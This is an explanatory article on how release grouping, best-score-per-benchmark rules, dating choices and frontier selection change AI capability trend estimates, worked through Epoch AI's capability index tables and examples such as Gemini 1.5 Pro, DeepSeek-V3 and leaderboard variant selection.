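# How grouping model releases and combining benchmark scores affects estimates of AI capability trends

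## What is counted when a capability trend is fitted

A capability trend is a line fitted to AI models' test scores over time. Its slope is a rate of progress, expressed as points a year on an index or as a doubling time in months. Research groups publish these trends to show how fast AI systems are improving and to project future progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results for AI models, found that the best score on its own index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It fitted a straight line to 13 models to get this figure. Its dataset holds far more models than that, so Epoch had to decide what counted as a separate model, which score and date to give each one, and which models to include in the fit.

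### Benchmarks, versions and configurations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In each run, one model attempts the tasks and receives a score, usually the share it solves. Answers vary from run to run, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, and averages the results. The score also depends on how the tester words the prompt and on other settings. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts. A few models score below the 25% expected from random guessing because they write their answers in the wrong format.

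The word "model" is loose too. One product name can cover several sets of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash is an example. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, the name covers four versions released over about five months:

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Release date | Index score | Confidence interval |
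|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 140.55 | 136.89 to 146.50 |
| May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | 142.30 | 139.70 to 147.65 |
| June 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 140.31 | 137.58 to 145.90 |
| September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 143.18 | 134.59 to 150.09 |

A *model version* is one fixed set of weights under one identifier, which usually includes a date. A later version does not necessarily score higher. The June version scores two points below the May version, although all four intervals overlap.

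Users can also run each version with different settings, such as thinking effort, tools or provider (the company whose servers run the model). A *configuration* is one version run with a particular set of these settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can cap its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For the April version, Epoch's table has one row with no stated cap, one with a cap of 16,000 tokens and one with a cap of 24,000. Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has made public, has one row for Moonshot's own service and another for the hosting company Fireworks.

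An *entry* is a row that a dataset treats as one model, with one score and one date. Epoch computes a single index score, 140.55, for the April version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its three configurations share one entry. In total, Gemini 2.5 Flash has four entries in the index. It would have at least six if each configuration were counted separately, and only one if entries were grouped by product name. The *unit of analysis* is whatever counts as one data point, and the *release grouping* is the rule that merges configurations or versions into entries.

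Changing a model's settings can affect its score more than updating the model does. An older table from Epoch AI scored each configuration separately, including on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% of them without extended thinking, 47% with a budget of 16,000 tokens, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000, all with the same weights and release date. Three versions of GPT-4o, released in May, August and November 2024, each solved 6%. On the whole index, Claude's score ranged from 136.2 to 139.2 depending on its settings, while six months of updates changed GPT-4o's score by less than one point.

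### From test runs to a trend line

Six steps lead from the runs to the line:

1. Group the runs into entries.
2. Choose one score per benchmark for each entry.
3. Combine the benchmarks into one number.
4. Give each entry a date.
5. Select the entries to fit, usually the frontier.
6. Fit the line.

Merging several configurations of a model into one entry requires choosing a single score for each benchmark. For the four configurations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest score on OTIS Mock AIME is 58%, the average is 45%, and the score without extended thinking is 22%. Each is a reasonable choice for some purpose. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, an entry keeps its highest score on each benchmark, and only configurations with the same name and release day share an entry.

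Combining benchmarks is necessary because no single one stays useful for long. According to Epoch AI, most saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A benchmark that is too hard also fails to separate models, because they all score near zero. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME. A somewhat better or worse model would have scored about the same on both.

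A *composite index* combines easy and hard benchmarks into one number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those anchor values are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that a single ECI value or slope has no meaning until it is compared with another. A rise from 100 to 110 is meant to be as large an advance as a rise from 140 to 150, and a slope of 14 points a year can be compared with a slope of 6. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, instead uses the *time horizon*, which has a natural unit. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

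Fitting a trend also requires a rule for dating each model. Epoch AI's table lists both a version release date and a publication date. All four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same publication date, 17 April 2025, five months before the last of them came out. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the publication date is 20 December 2024 and the version release date is 16 April 2025. Epoch uses release dates, which put o3's predecessor, o1, at the top of the index for 98 days from 17 December 2024, until a Gemini model passed it. With publication dates, o1 would have reached the top on 5 December and lost it to o3 after 15 days.

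Most trends then leave out most of the entries. They follow the *frontier*, the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they were released. A running maximum finds them:

1. Sort the entries by date. If several share a date, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Mark the first entry as a frontier point and record its score as the best so far.
3. Go to the next entry. If its score is higher than the best so far, mark it and record its score as the new best. If not, skip it.
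4. Repeat until no entries remain.

When Epoch AI applied a running maximum to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 frontier points remained. With so few points, adding or losing one can noticeably change the slope. A model that beats the previous record by any margin becomes a frontier point. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5 Pro is a frontier point because it scored 150.29 against GPT-5's 150.00, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 in July 2026, 0.89 points below the record at the time, so it does not affect the fitted line.

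Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each dataset in four forms. The first contains the models that were at the frontier when released. The second contains the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turn the frontier into a daily series, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next. A daily series gives more weight to models that lead for a long time. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, so it supplies one point to a fit over frontier releases and 352 points to a fit over daily maxima. The straight-line form is meant to prevent a faster release schedule from looking like faster progress.

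The last step is usually ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Write *t* for an entry's date as a number, *y* for its score, and *t̄* and *ȳ* for the averages over all fitted entries. Then

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Each entry contributes the product of its deviation from the average date and its deviation from the average score. The slope is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared date deviations. An entry far from the average date strongly affects the slope, and an entry at the average date does not affect it. Changing an entry's date therefore changes the slope in two ways, by shifting the point and by changing how much it counts.

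Some quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year, as METR's time horizon has. Researchers then fit the line to the natural logarithm of the quantity. If *H* is the horizon and ln *H* = *a* + *bt*, the horizon has doubled when *bt* has increased by ln 2, so

doubling time = ln 2 / b ≈ 0.693 / b

A slope of 2 a year gives a doubling time of 0.35 years, a little over four months. A steeper slope shortens the doubling time by a smaller percentage, so a slope 25% steeper shortens it by 20%. The formula does not apply to a slope in ECI points. As a rough comparison, when Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

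### A toy example

Suppose model A scores 50 in January and model B scores 55 in April. In July, A's developer releases a new version that scores 60. If the two versions of A share an entry, that entry keeps the better score.

| Treatment of A's versions | Frontier | Leader in February | Leader in May | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | A 50 (January), B 55 (April), new A 60 (July) | A, at 50 | B, at 55 | 20 points a year |
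| Merged at the first date | A 60 (January) | A, at 60 | A, at 60 | Undefined |
| Merged at the last date | B 55 (April), A 60 (July) | None | B, at 55 | 20 points a year |

With separate entries, the dates in months are 0, 3 and 6, and their average is 3. The date deviations are −3, 0 and 3, and the score deviations are −5, 0 and 5. The products of the paired deviations add up to 30, and the squared date deviations add up to 18. The slope is 30/18, or 1.67 points a month, which is 20 points a year. B falls on the average date, so a score of 51 or 59 would give the same slope.

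Merging A's releases at the first date gives A a January score that no version of it reached until July. B then never leads, although in April it was the best model tested so far. Only one frontier point remains, so no slope can be fitted. Merging at the last date removes the January release from the record, and the slope stays at 20 only because the three original points happen to lie on a straight line.

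Adding an older model, Z, that scored 40 in January of the previous year makes it possible to compute all three slopes. The frontier rises by 12.8 points a year with separate entries, by 20.0 with A merged at the first date, and by 12.9 with A merged at the last date. Using the first date makes progress look more than 50% faster because it moves the July score back by six months and drops B from the fit.

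A grouping rule can affect both which model appears to lead at a given date and how steep the trend line is, and it can change one without much changing the other. Merging A's releases under the last release date barely changes the slope, but it makes Z, which scored 40, appear to lead in February, when a model that scored 50 was already out.

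## One score per model under Epoch's best-result rule

An entry in the ECI keeps its highest score on each benchmark, whichever thinking effort or provider produced it. Epoch AI chose this rule to capture "the upper end of each model's capabilities". Let *s*(*m*, *c*, *b*) be the score of model *m* in configuration *c* on benchmark *b*. The entry for *m* then receives

y(m, b) = max over c of s(m, c, b)

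and only the values of *y* go into the index. Because Epoch takes the maximum separately for each benchmark, one entry can hold a mathematics score from one setting and a coding score from another.

### How the rule replaced separate configurations

Before adopting this rule, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 two rows in the index's launch table, one at 150.00 with medium thinking effort and one at 149.63 with high effort. Epoch also used a single setting to fix the scale. In a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post on the forum LessWrong, it explained that it had scaled the index so that "GPT-5 (medium) gets 150".

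*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also treats the same model at different levels of thinking effort as different models. Its fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On the paper's own scale, GPT-5-high scores 2.65, o3-high 2.51 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens 2.22. For other settings, the paper uses the highest score, such as the better of a model's results with and without worked examples in the prompt.

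Judging by its tables, Epoch AI switched to one row per model around the end of 2025. The newest model in the launch table came out on 29 September 2025, and the paper, with data up to 17 November, still kept thinking efforts separate. Epoch AI gave each model one row in a table whose newest model came out on 17 December 2025. That table lists GPT-5 once, as "GPT-5 (high)", with a score of 150.00.

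Epoch says it uses the present rule because it aims to measure the upper end of capability. *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, an undated news summary by Mordi, gives another reason, which is that models tested in several configurations had been counted several times. The launch table does contain such repeats, with 14 models that have more than one thinking setting and together fill 30 configurations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has four, so a line fitted to every row would give it four times the weight of a model with one setting. Fitting the line to the frontier avoids this because a running maximum keeps only the best row for any release day.

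Merging a model's settings into one entry also fills gaps in its record. In the part of the launch table that covers three benchmarks, OpenAI's o1 has a score on OTIS Mock AIME only at medium effort (73%) and a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, only at high effort (9%). Merging gives o1 both scores, so it more easily reaches the minimum number of results Epoch requires to report an index value. Incomplete records may also explain why GPT-5's index score was 0.37 points lower at high effort than at medium effort, even though high effort did better on both benchmarks shown (91% to 87% and 27% to 25%).

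It is hard to tell how much the new rule raised scores, because Epoch also refitted the whole index on newer data between the launch and December tables, and that alone changes old scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each had two settings at launch. From its best launch row to the December table, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 142.50 to 146.42, and Opus 4.1 rose from 140.63 to 143.84. But Kimi K2, which had only one setting at launch, rose more, from 134.87 to 140.36.

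### A combination that no setting achieves

Suppose a model has two effort settings. On low effort, it answers quickly and does well on a coding benchmark with a time limit. On high effort, it does better on science questions but runs out of time on some of the coding tasks. A competing model has one setting.

| Entry | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, low effort | 70% | 50% | 60% |
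| Model, high effort | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model, best per benchmark | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Rival | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The rival has a higher average than either setting alone, yet it ranks below the merged entry. The merged entry's 70% average fairly describes what a user gets by switching to the right setting for each kind of task, but it overstates what a user gets by keeping one setting throughout.

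In Epoch's launch data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its best OTIS Mock AIME score, 58%, with 64,000 thinking tokens and its best FrontierMath score, 4%, with 16,000. With 64,000, it scored 3% on FrontierMath. An entry using the best score on each benchmark would combine 58% with 4%, although none of the four settings produced both. OpenAI's o1-mini shows the same pattern, with 47% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath at high effort, and 45% and 2% at medium effort. Differences of one percentage point on FrontierMath may well be luck.

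A frontier trend still takes a maximum when each configuration has its own index score, because the running maximum selects the highest of those scores on the release day. The merged entry scores at least as high, provided that every setting took the same tests and the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks stays fixed. In the example, the best setting averages 65%, while averaging the best result on each benchmark gives 70%. Epoch's change therefore moved the selection of the best setting from the finished index score to the individual benchmark.

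### How noise raises a maximum

Even when no setting is better than another, the highest of several measured scores tends to lie above the true score. For two settings the size of this excess follows from a short calculation. Suppose both have the same true score μ, and each measured score, *X*₁ or *X*₂, has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them:

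max(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + |X₁ − X₂|/2

The average has expected value μ. The difference *X*₁ − *X*₂ has standard deviation *s*√2, and its expected absolute value is 2*s*/√π. The higher score's expected excess over μ is half of that, *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*. For more settings, the expected excess has to be computed numerically. It is about 1.16*s* for five settings and 1.54*s* for ten, so each added setting increases it by less.

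The simplest estimate of *s* treats a benchmark as *n* independent questions, each with the same chance *p* of a correct answer:

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error for a true score of 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. The best of five settings that each have a true score of 80% would then score about 83.3% on average.

Repeated runs on the same questions usually vary less than this. A model solves some questions nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, and neither kind adds much variation between runs. If question *i* has its own success probability *pᵢ*, the standard deviation of one run is

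s = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Suppose the model always solves 70% of the questions, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 20% half of the time. Its average is still 80%, but only its results on the last group vary, so *s* falls to 1.6 points. A benchmark may also happen to contain questions that suit a model, but this raises the scores of all the model's settings together and so adds little to the gap between the best setting and the rest.

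Averaging shrinks the excess further. Taking the mean of 16 runs, as Epoch AI does for most models on GPQA Diamond, divides *s* by four. The table gives the expected excess, in percentage points, for a true score of 80% on 198 questions:

| Equally good settings | One run, all questions alike | One run, mixed questions | Mean of 16 runs, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
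| 5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

These figures are for settings of equal quality, where the excess is largest. When one setting is clearly better, it gets the higher score nearly every time, so luck adds little. If two settings' true scores differ by 2*s*, the expected excess over the higher true score is only 0.05*s*. Most of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 22% and 58% on OTIS Mock AIME is a real effect of longer thinking. The bias matters more for settings that hardly differ, such as two providers serving the same weights.

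### From an inflated score to a steeper slope

An excess that is the same for every model raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. In a composite index, it may not even raise the line, because the fit can treat a benchmark on which every model scores two points too high as a slightly easier benchmark. The slope changes when the excess grows over time.

Newer models have more settings. All 14 models in Epoch's launch table that have several thinking settings came out in September 2024 or later. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the versions of GPT-4o have one configuration each. Leading models may also be tested more than others, and Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main laboratories. Extra runs of one setting reduce the bias if the tester averages them, but extra settings or submissions increase it if the tester keeps only the best result.

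Comparing the excess with a slope requires converting it into index points. In a worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rise from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. One index point therefore corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. An excess of 3.3 percentage points on every benchmark would add about 0.7 index points if all benchmarks resembled ARC-AGI and about 1.7 if all resembled WeirdML.

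If the excess grew from zero to 1.7 index points over two years, as the number of settings per model rose from one to five, it would add roughly 0.8 points a year to the slope. That is 6% of the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier since September 2024. With the mean of 16 runs on mixed questions, the excess is about 0.5 percentage points, or at most a quarter of an index point, and would add about 0.1 points a year. So noise in the maximum is a small part of the measured trend for benchmarks that Epoch runs many times itself. It could be a larger part for outside leaderboards that report single runs, and 32 of the 59 benchmarks in the current index come from such leaderboards.

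The statistical model behind the index does not correct for this. It includes a noise term for each benchmark, which widens the uncertainty around an AI model's score, but it treats each benchmark score as an ordinary measurement rather than the highest of several.

The scaling of the index partly hides the effect. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, stay 20 points apart however much luck went into GPT-5's scores. If luck inflates the underlying distance between them by 5%, the scaling shrinks every other distance on the index by about 5%. Progress between the anchors then looks unchanged, and progress before Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks slower than it was. The ratio of recent to earlier progress, which people use the index to measure, still comes out too high.

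A frontier fit then adds a second round of selection, because an entry with a lucky score is more likely to set a record. This happens under any grouping rule. As more developers release models of similar quality, more entries are close enough to set each record, so a lucky score is more likely to produce one.

### Best performance, a fixed setting or an average

The main argument for Epoch's rule is that a capability is something a model can do when someone uses it well. A low score often has a trivial cause, such as a wrong answer format, a poor prompt or a faulty provider. Few mistakes in a test setup raise a score, so the highest result is often closer to what the model can do than the average is.

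The argument is weaker for someone who wants to know how models perform in ordinary use. The highest-scoring setting may cost many times more than the default, and the index doesn't account for price. Ho and colleagues caution that test settings, including the prompt and the amount of computation, often differ from those in real products.

Testing every model in a fixed setting makes comparisons easier to interpret, but the choice of setting can change the trend far more than noise does. In the launch table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model released in June 2024, scored 130.00. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the same line 466 days later, scored 138.07 without extended thinking and 142.50 with a budget of 32,000 tokens. That is a rise of 6.3 points a year without extended thinking and 9.8 with it. Both rates are correct, but the lower one leaves out most of what Anthropic gained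 by training its models to reason at length. The higher one compares a model using extended thinking with one that had no such mode.

It is also unclear what a fixed setting would be, because the models have no setting in common. OpenAI labels effort levels with words such as "medium" and "high", and the labels change. In the December table, GPT-5 is marked "high" and GPT-5.2 is marked "xhigh". Anthropic's models take a number of tokens instead, and the launch table lists Claude Opus 4 at 16,000, Claude Opus 4.1 at 27,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 32,000.

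A fixed budget partly solves this. The tester gives every model the same number of tokens, amount of money or time, and takes the best result within that limit, so the trend measures progress at a constant budget. The unit matters because token prices differ between models and change over time. If prices fall, newer models can think for longer under a dollar limit but not under a token limit. Any fixed budget also becomes less relevant over time, because a limit that was generous in 2024 may cut off a newer model halfway through tasks it could finish.

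Averaging a model's scores across settings removes the upward bias, but it makes the result depend on which settings Epoch tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 45% on OTIS Mock AIME would fall if Epoch added a setting with a short thinking budget, even though the model had not changed. Averaging repeated runs of one setting avoids this problem, and Epoch already does this before it takes the maximum across settings.

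Testers can also use the best setting without the upward bias that comes from picking the highest score. They run every setting once, then rerun the winner and report only the second result. The error in that result is independent of the choice, so on average it equals the selected setting's true score. This requires one more run per model and benchmark, which adds little work for multiple-choice questions but a lot for tasks that take hours. It may not be possible for results that others have published.

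### Selection before a model is published

Developers can also select among variants of a model before any outside group sees a score. Singh and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several variants privately and release only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

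If 27 variants were equally good, the best measured rating would be about 2.0*s* above their true rating. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the expected best rating by roughly 100 points. When they submitted identical copies of a model under different names, the copies received different ratings, which shows that some of the spread between variants is noise.

The Arena's operators disputed the simulation. They argued that the best of several variants may win because it is better, in which case choosing it does not distort the result, and that a developer who submits more variants for testing is not treating other developers unfairly. The first objection has merit when variants differ in quality, since a developer who builds ten models and releases the best has a better model. It does not account for the part of the lead that comes from chance. The simulation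 alone cannot show how large that part is, but new votes collected after the release can, for the same reason that a second run of the winning setting can.

The ECI excludes Arena ratings because it accepts only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1. But developers can also be selective with ordinary benchmarks by publishing only favorable results. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that relying on these reports alone could bias its estimates, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome.

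This reply covers most of the index, since Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. Epoch relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are largely older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, on which recent models score close to the maximum. Flattering reports on those tests would mainly affect older models and are unlikely to explain a steep recent slope. The reply doesn't address Epoch's own selection of scores, because even when an independent leaderboard publishes every result for a model, the index keeps only the highest.

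### Two scores for one model on one day

The results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on what counts as a setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. To take part, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it each new observation, carries out its moves and decides what it can still see of earlier steps. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

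| Harness | Score | Who designed the context management |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | Neutral between providers |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | OpenAI |

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to use when comparing models because the Standard harness is neutral between providers, so differences in scores come from the models. On the Provider Adapter harness, part of the difference may come from the features OpenAI built to manage its model's context.

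The gap of 37 percentage points is too large to be noise. Astra solved nearly everything with the second harness, so 99.9% is the better measure of what the model can do when used well. But if the earlier models ran only on the Standard harness, using that score in a trend would add a 37-point rise that came only from changing the software around the model.

Epoch's published rule gives thinking effort and provider as examples of settings and does not list harnesses. If harnesses counted as settings, Astra's entry would keep the 99.9% score. This has not come up because the current index includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. Ho and colleagues faced a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, because developers have built many specialised agent programs for it. Ho and colleagues excluded those programs, partly because a system tuned to one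 benchmark could receive an unrepresentative capability score. In their December 2025 summary of the paper, they suggested building evaluation infrastructure that would make scores comparable across models.

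## How versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were grouped and dated

Different thinking efforts of one model version share a release date, so merging them leaves the score's date clear. Merging versions released months apart can pair one version's score with another version's date. Epoch AI's same-day rule now prevents this, but Epoch seems to have used a different rule for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a former flagship model from Google DeepMind, in an older table.

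### Gemini 1.5 Pro in two tables

In a table with data to December 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one entry. In a later table, with data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gave it two:

| Table | Entry | Release date | Index score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.32 | 125.18 to 134.01 |
| September 2026 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 14 May 2024 | 127.17 | 122.61 to 129.41 |
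| September 2026 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Sept 2024) | 24 September 2024 | 132.69 | 128.52 to 133.75 |

The single entry has almost the same score as the later version and almost the same date as the earlier one. The matching score probably isn't a result of Epoch refitting the index between the two tables, because the scores of most comparable models barely changed. Claude 3 Opus went from 126.57 to 126.51, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from 128.33 to 128.80, and the May version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 122.47 to 122.50. A few scores changed more (Llama 3-70B gained 3.4 points), but a fall of five points for the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro would be unusual.

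The December table most likely merged both versions, keeping the best results and the earlier date. This is inferred from the numbers, as Epoch has not described such a merger alongside either table. The entry may instead have held only the September version's results under the wrong date. Either way, a score from September counts as a score from May in a trend based on the table.

The December table lists versions of some other models separately, with entries for the May and September versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and three entries for GPT-4o.

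The merger changed which model appeared to lead in the summer of 2024. In the December table, Gemini 1.5 Pro passes GPT-4o on 24 May 2024 and leads for 111 days, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00, came out 27 days into that period and therefore never leads.

In the September 2026 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets a record on 20 June and leads for 84 days. Gemini 1.5 Pro never leads the whole index. Its May version scored lower than GPT-4o, released a day earlier, and its better September version came out 12 days after o1-mini, which scored 136.64. The September version does set a record among models not trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch fits a separate line to these non-reasoning models.

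### DeepSeek-V3 and the entries whose dates moved

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also has one entry in the older December table and two in the September table. The December entry is dated 24 March 2025 and scores 136.50. The September table lists the original version of 26 December 2024 at 133.12 and the March 2025 version at 137.08. The December table therefore uses the later version's date, whereas it uses the earlier one for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It labels the entry "DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)", so Epoch may have left out the original version rather than merged the two.

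This didn't affect the overall frontier, because OpenAI's o1 already scored above 142 when the first version of DeepSeek-V3 came out. It matters more when comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights are private. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. DeepSeek-V3 is too old for that estimate, but its two versions came out 88 days apart, so a dating error could be almost as large as the gap.

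One way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to count the days since a closed model first scored at least as high. From the September table, this lag works out to 105 days for the December version of DeepSeek-V3 and 97 days for the March version. Merging the two versions under the earlier release date and the higher score would reduce the lag to 9 days, because o1, released on 17 December 2024, was the first closed model to pass that score of 137.08.

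Some entries kept roughly the same score but moved in time:

| Model | Date in the December table | Date in the September table | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 May 2024 | 27 September 2023 | 243 days earlier |
| Grok-3 mini | 9 April 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 76 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 9 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 9 days earlier |

Mistral 7B is a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Its two dates come from separate versions. A more detailed table that Epoch AI published in July 2026 lists one from September 2023 and another from May 2024, and assigns both to the same group. The September 2026 table calls the entry "Mistral 7B v0.1" and gives it the earlier date.

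Mistral 7B scored about 111, far below GPT-4, so its date doesn't affect the main frontier. It does affect a trend for small models. With the earlier date, Mistral 7B already holds the record among models with about 7 billion parameters when Google releases Gemma 7B in February 2024, and Gemma falls 0.2 points short. With the later date, Gemma sets the record.

Grok-3 mini, from the American company xAI, likewise never led the index. But xAI's next record, Grok 4, came out on 9 July 2025 and scored almost six points more than Grok-3 mini. That gain took 91 days if Grok-3 mini's old release date is used, but only 15 days with the new one. Anyone comparing rates of progress between companies would need to determine which date is right.

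Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one of the three on the main frontier. Changing its date from 31 March to 9 April changes the calculated slope since September 2024 by only 0.04 points a year and adds nine days to o1's time at the top.

### Which date a merged entry should have

A release can have several plausible dates, and each causes a different error if the entry keeps the best score of any version:

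| Date | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or first publication | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | Credits a later version's score to a time when only an earlier model, or none, was available |
| Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version of 25 March 2025 | Too early if the developer changed the weights before the final release |
| API access | Grok 3, 9 April 2025, 51 days after its publication date | Too late if people could already use the model in an app |
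| General release | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June 2025, 12 days after the matching preview | Too late if the preview had the same weights |
| Best-scoring version | DeepSeek-V3, 24 March 2025 | Removes the earlier version, so weaker models can appear to set records |

An API (application programming interface) lets testers run a model from their own software. For many benchmarks, outsiders can first measure a model's score when its API becomes available.

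Epoch's tables do not always use the same kind of date. The December table dates the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its general release on 17 June, while the September table uses the preview of 5 June. The September table also dates its entry "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to 25 January 2024. In the July table, that group contains one version from 6 November 2023 and another from 25 January 2024. The dates of Yi-34B and Yi 6B, two models from the Chinese company 01.AI, are swapped between the December and September tables.

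Dating a single Gemini 1.5 Pro entry in different ways shows how much can depend on this. The calculation uses the September table, gives the entry its best score of 132.69 and leaves all other scores and dates unchanged:

| Date of the single entry | Days at the top of the index | Slope of the non-reasoning frontier, points a year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024, publication date | 210 | 5.1 |
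| 14 May 2024, earliest version with an index score | 121 | 6.3 |
| 24 May 2024, date in the December table | 111 | 6.3 |
| 24 September 2024, best-scoring version | 0 | 6.4 |

With the February date, Gemini 1.5 Pro takes the lead from GPT-4 and four later records disappear, including those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. A high score early in the period also flattens the line. The two dates in May give nearly the same slope as the September date, although they make Gemini 1.5 Pro the leader for about four months.

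Pairing each score with the date of the version tested avoids these errors, but it requires enough results for every version. Epoch drops any entry with fewer than four benchmark scores. The February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro appears in the July table without an index score, so the model's index scores start three months after its publication date.

Splitting versions can also make a frontier point less certain. The December table has one entry for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025. The September table adds a version from December 2024, which becomes one of the ten non-reasoning frontier points. Its 90% interval runs from 124.33 to 136.92, more than twice as wide as the February version's. Recalculating the slope without the December 2024 version lowers it from 6.4 to 6.2 points a year.

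### Regrouping the models before GPT-4.5

Epoch starts its non-reasoning trend with GPT-4 in March 2023, which it considers the first true frontier model in the data, and ends it with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ten models set records in that period, and Epoch gives their rate of progress as 6 points a year. Recomputing the fit from the dates and scores in the September table gives a more precise 6.40 points a year. The products of the date and score deviations add up to 7,042 and the squared date deviations, in days, add up to 402,130, so the slope is 7,042/402,130, or 0.01751 points a day.

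Suppose all versions with the same name share one entry, which keeps their best score. GPT-4o then has one entry instead of three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has one instead of two. Correcting only the ten frontier points would give the wrong line, because a model that missed the record under the old grouping may set one under the new one. The running maximum has to be recalculated from the full list of models.

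Dating every entry to its first version leaves eight frontier points. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 score of 127.61 now counts from January, so Claude 3 Opus no longer sets a record in February. GPT-4o leads for one day before Gemini 1.5 Pro passes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October score counts from June. DeepSeek-V3 joins the frontier because its March 2025 score of 137.08 counts from December 2024.

Despite these changes, the slope is 6.44. Dating GPT-4 Turbo to 6 November 2023, when its earliest version came out, would give 6.36.

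For simplicity, Epoch also treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 therefore counts as non-reasoning and the March 2025 version as reasoning, regardless of how they were trained. A merged entry dated December 2024 puts the March score in the non-reasoning group. Leaving that entry out of this fit lowers the slope to 6.18.

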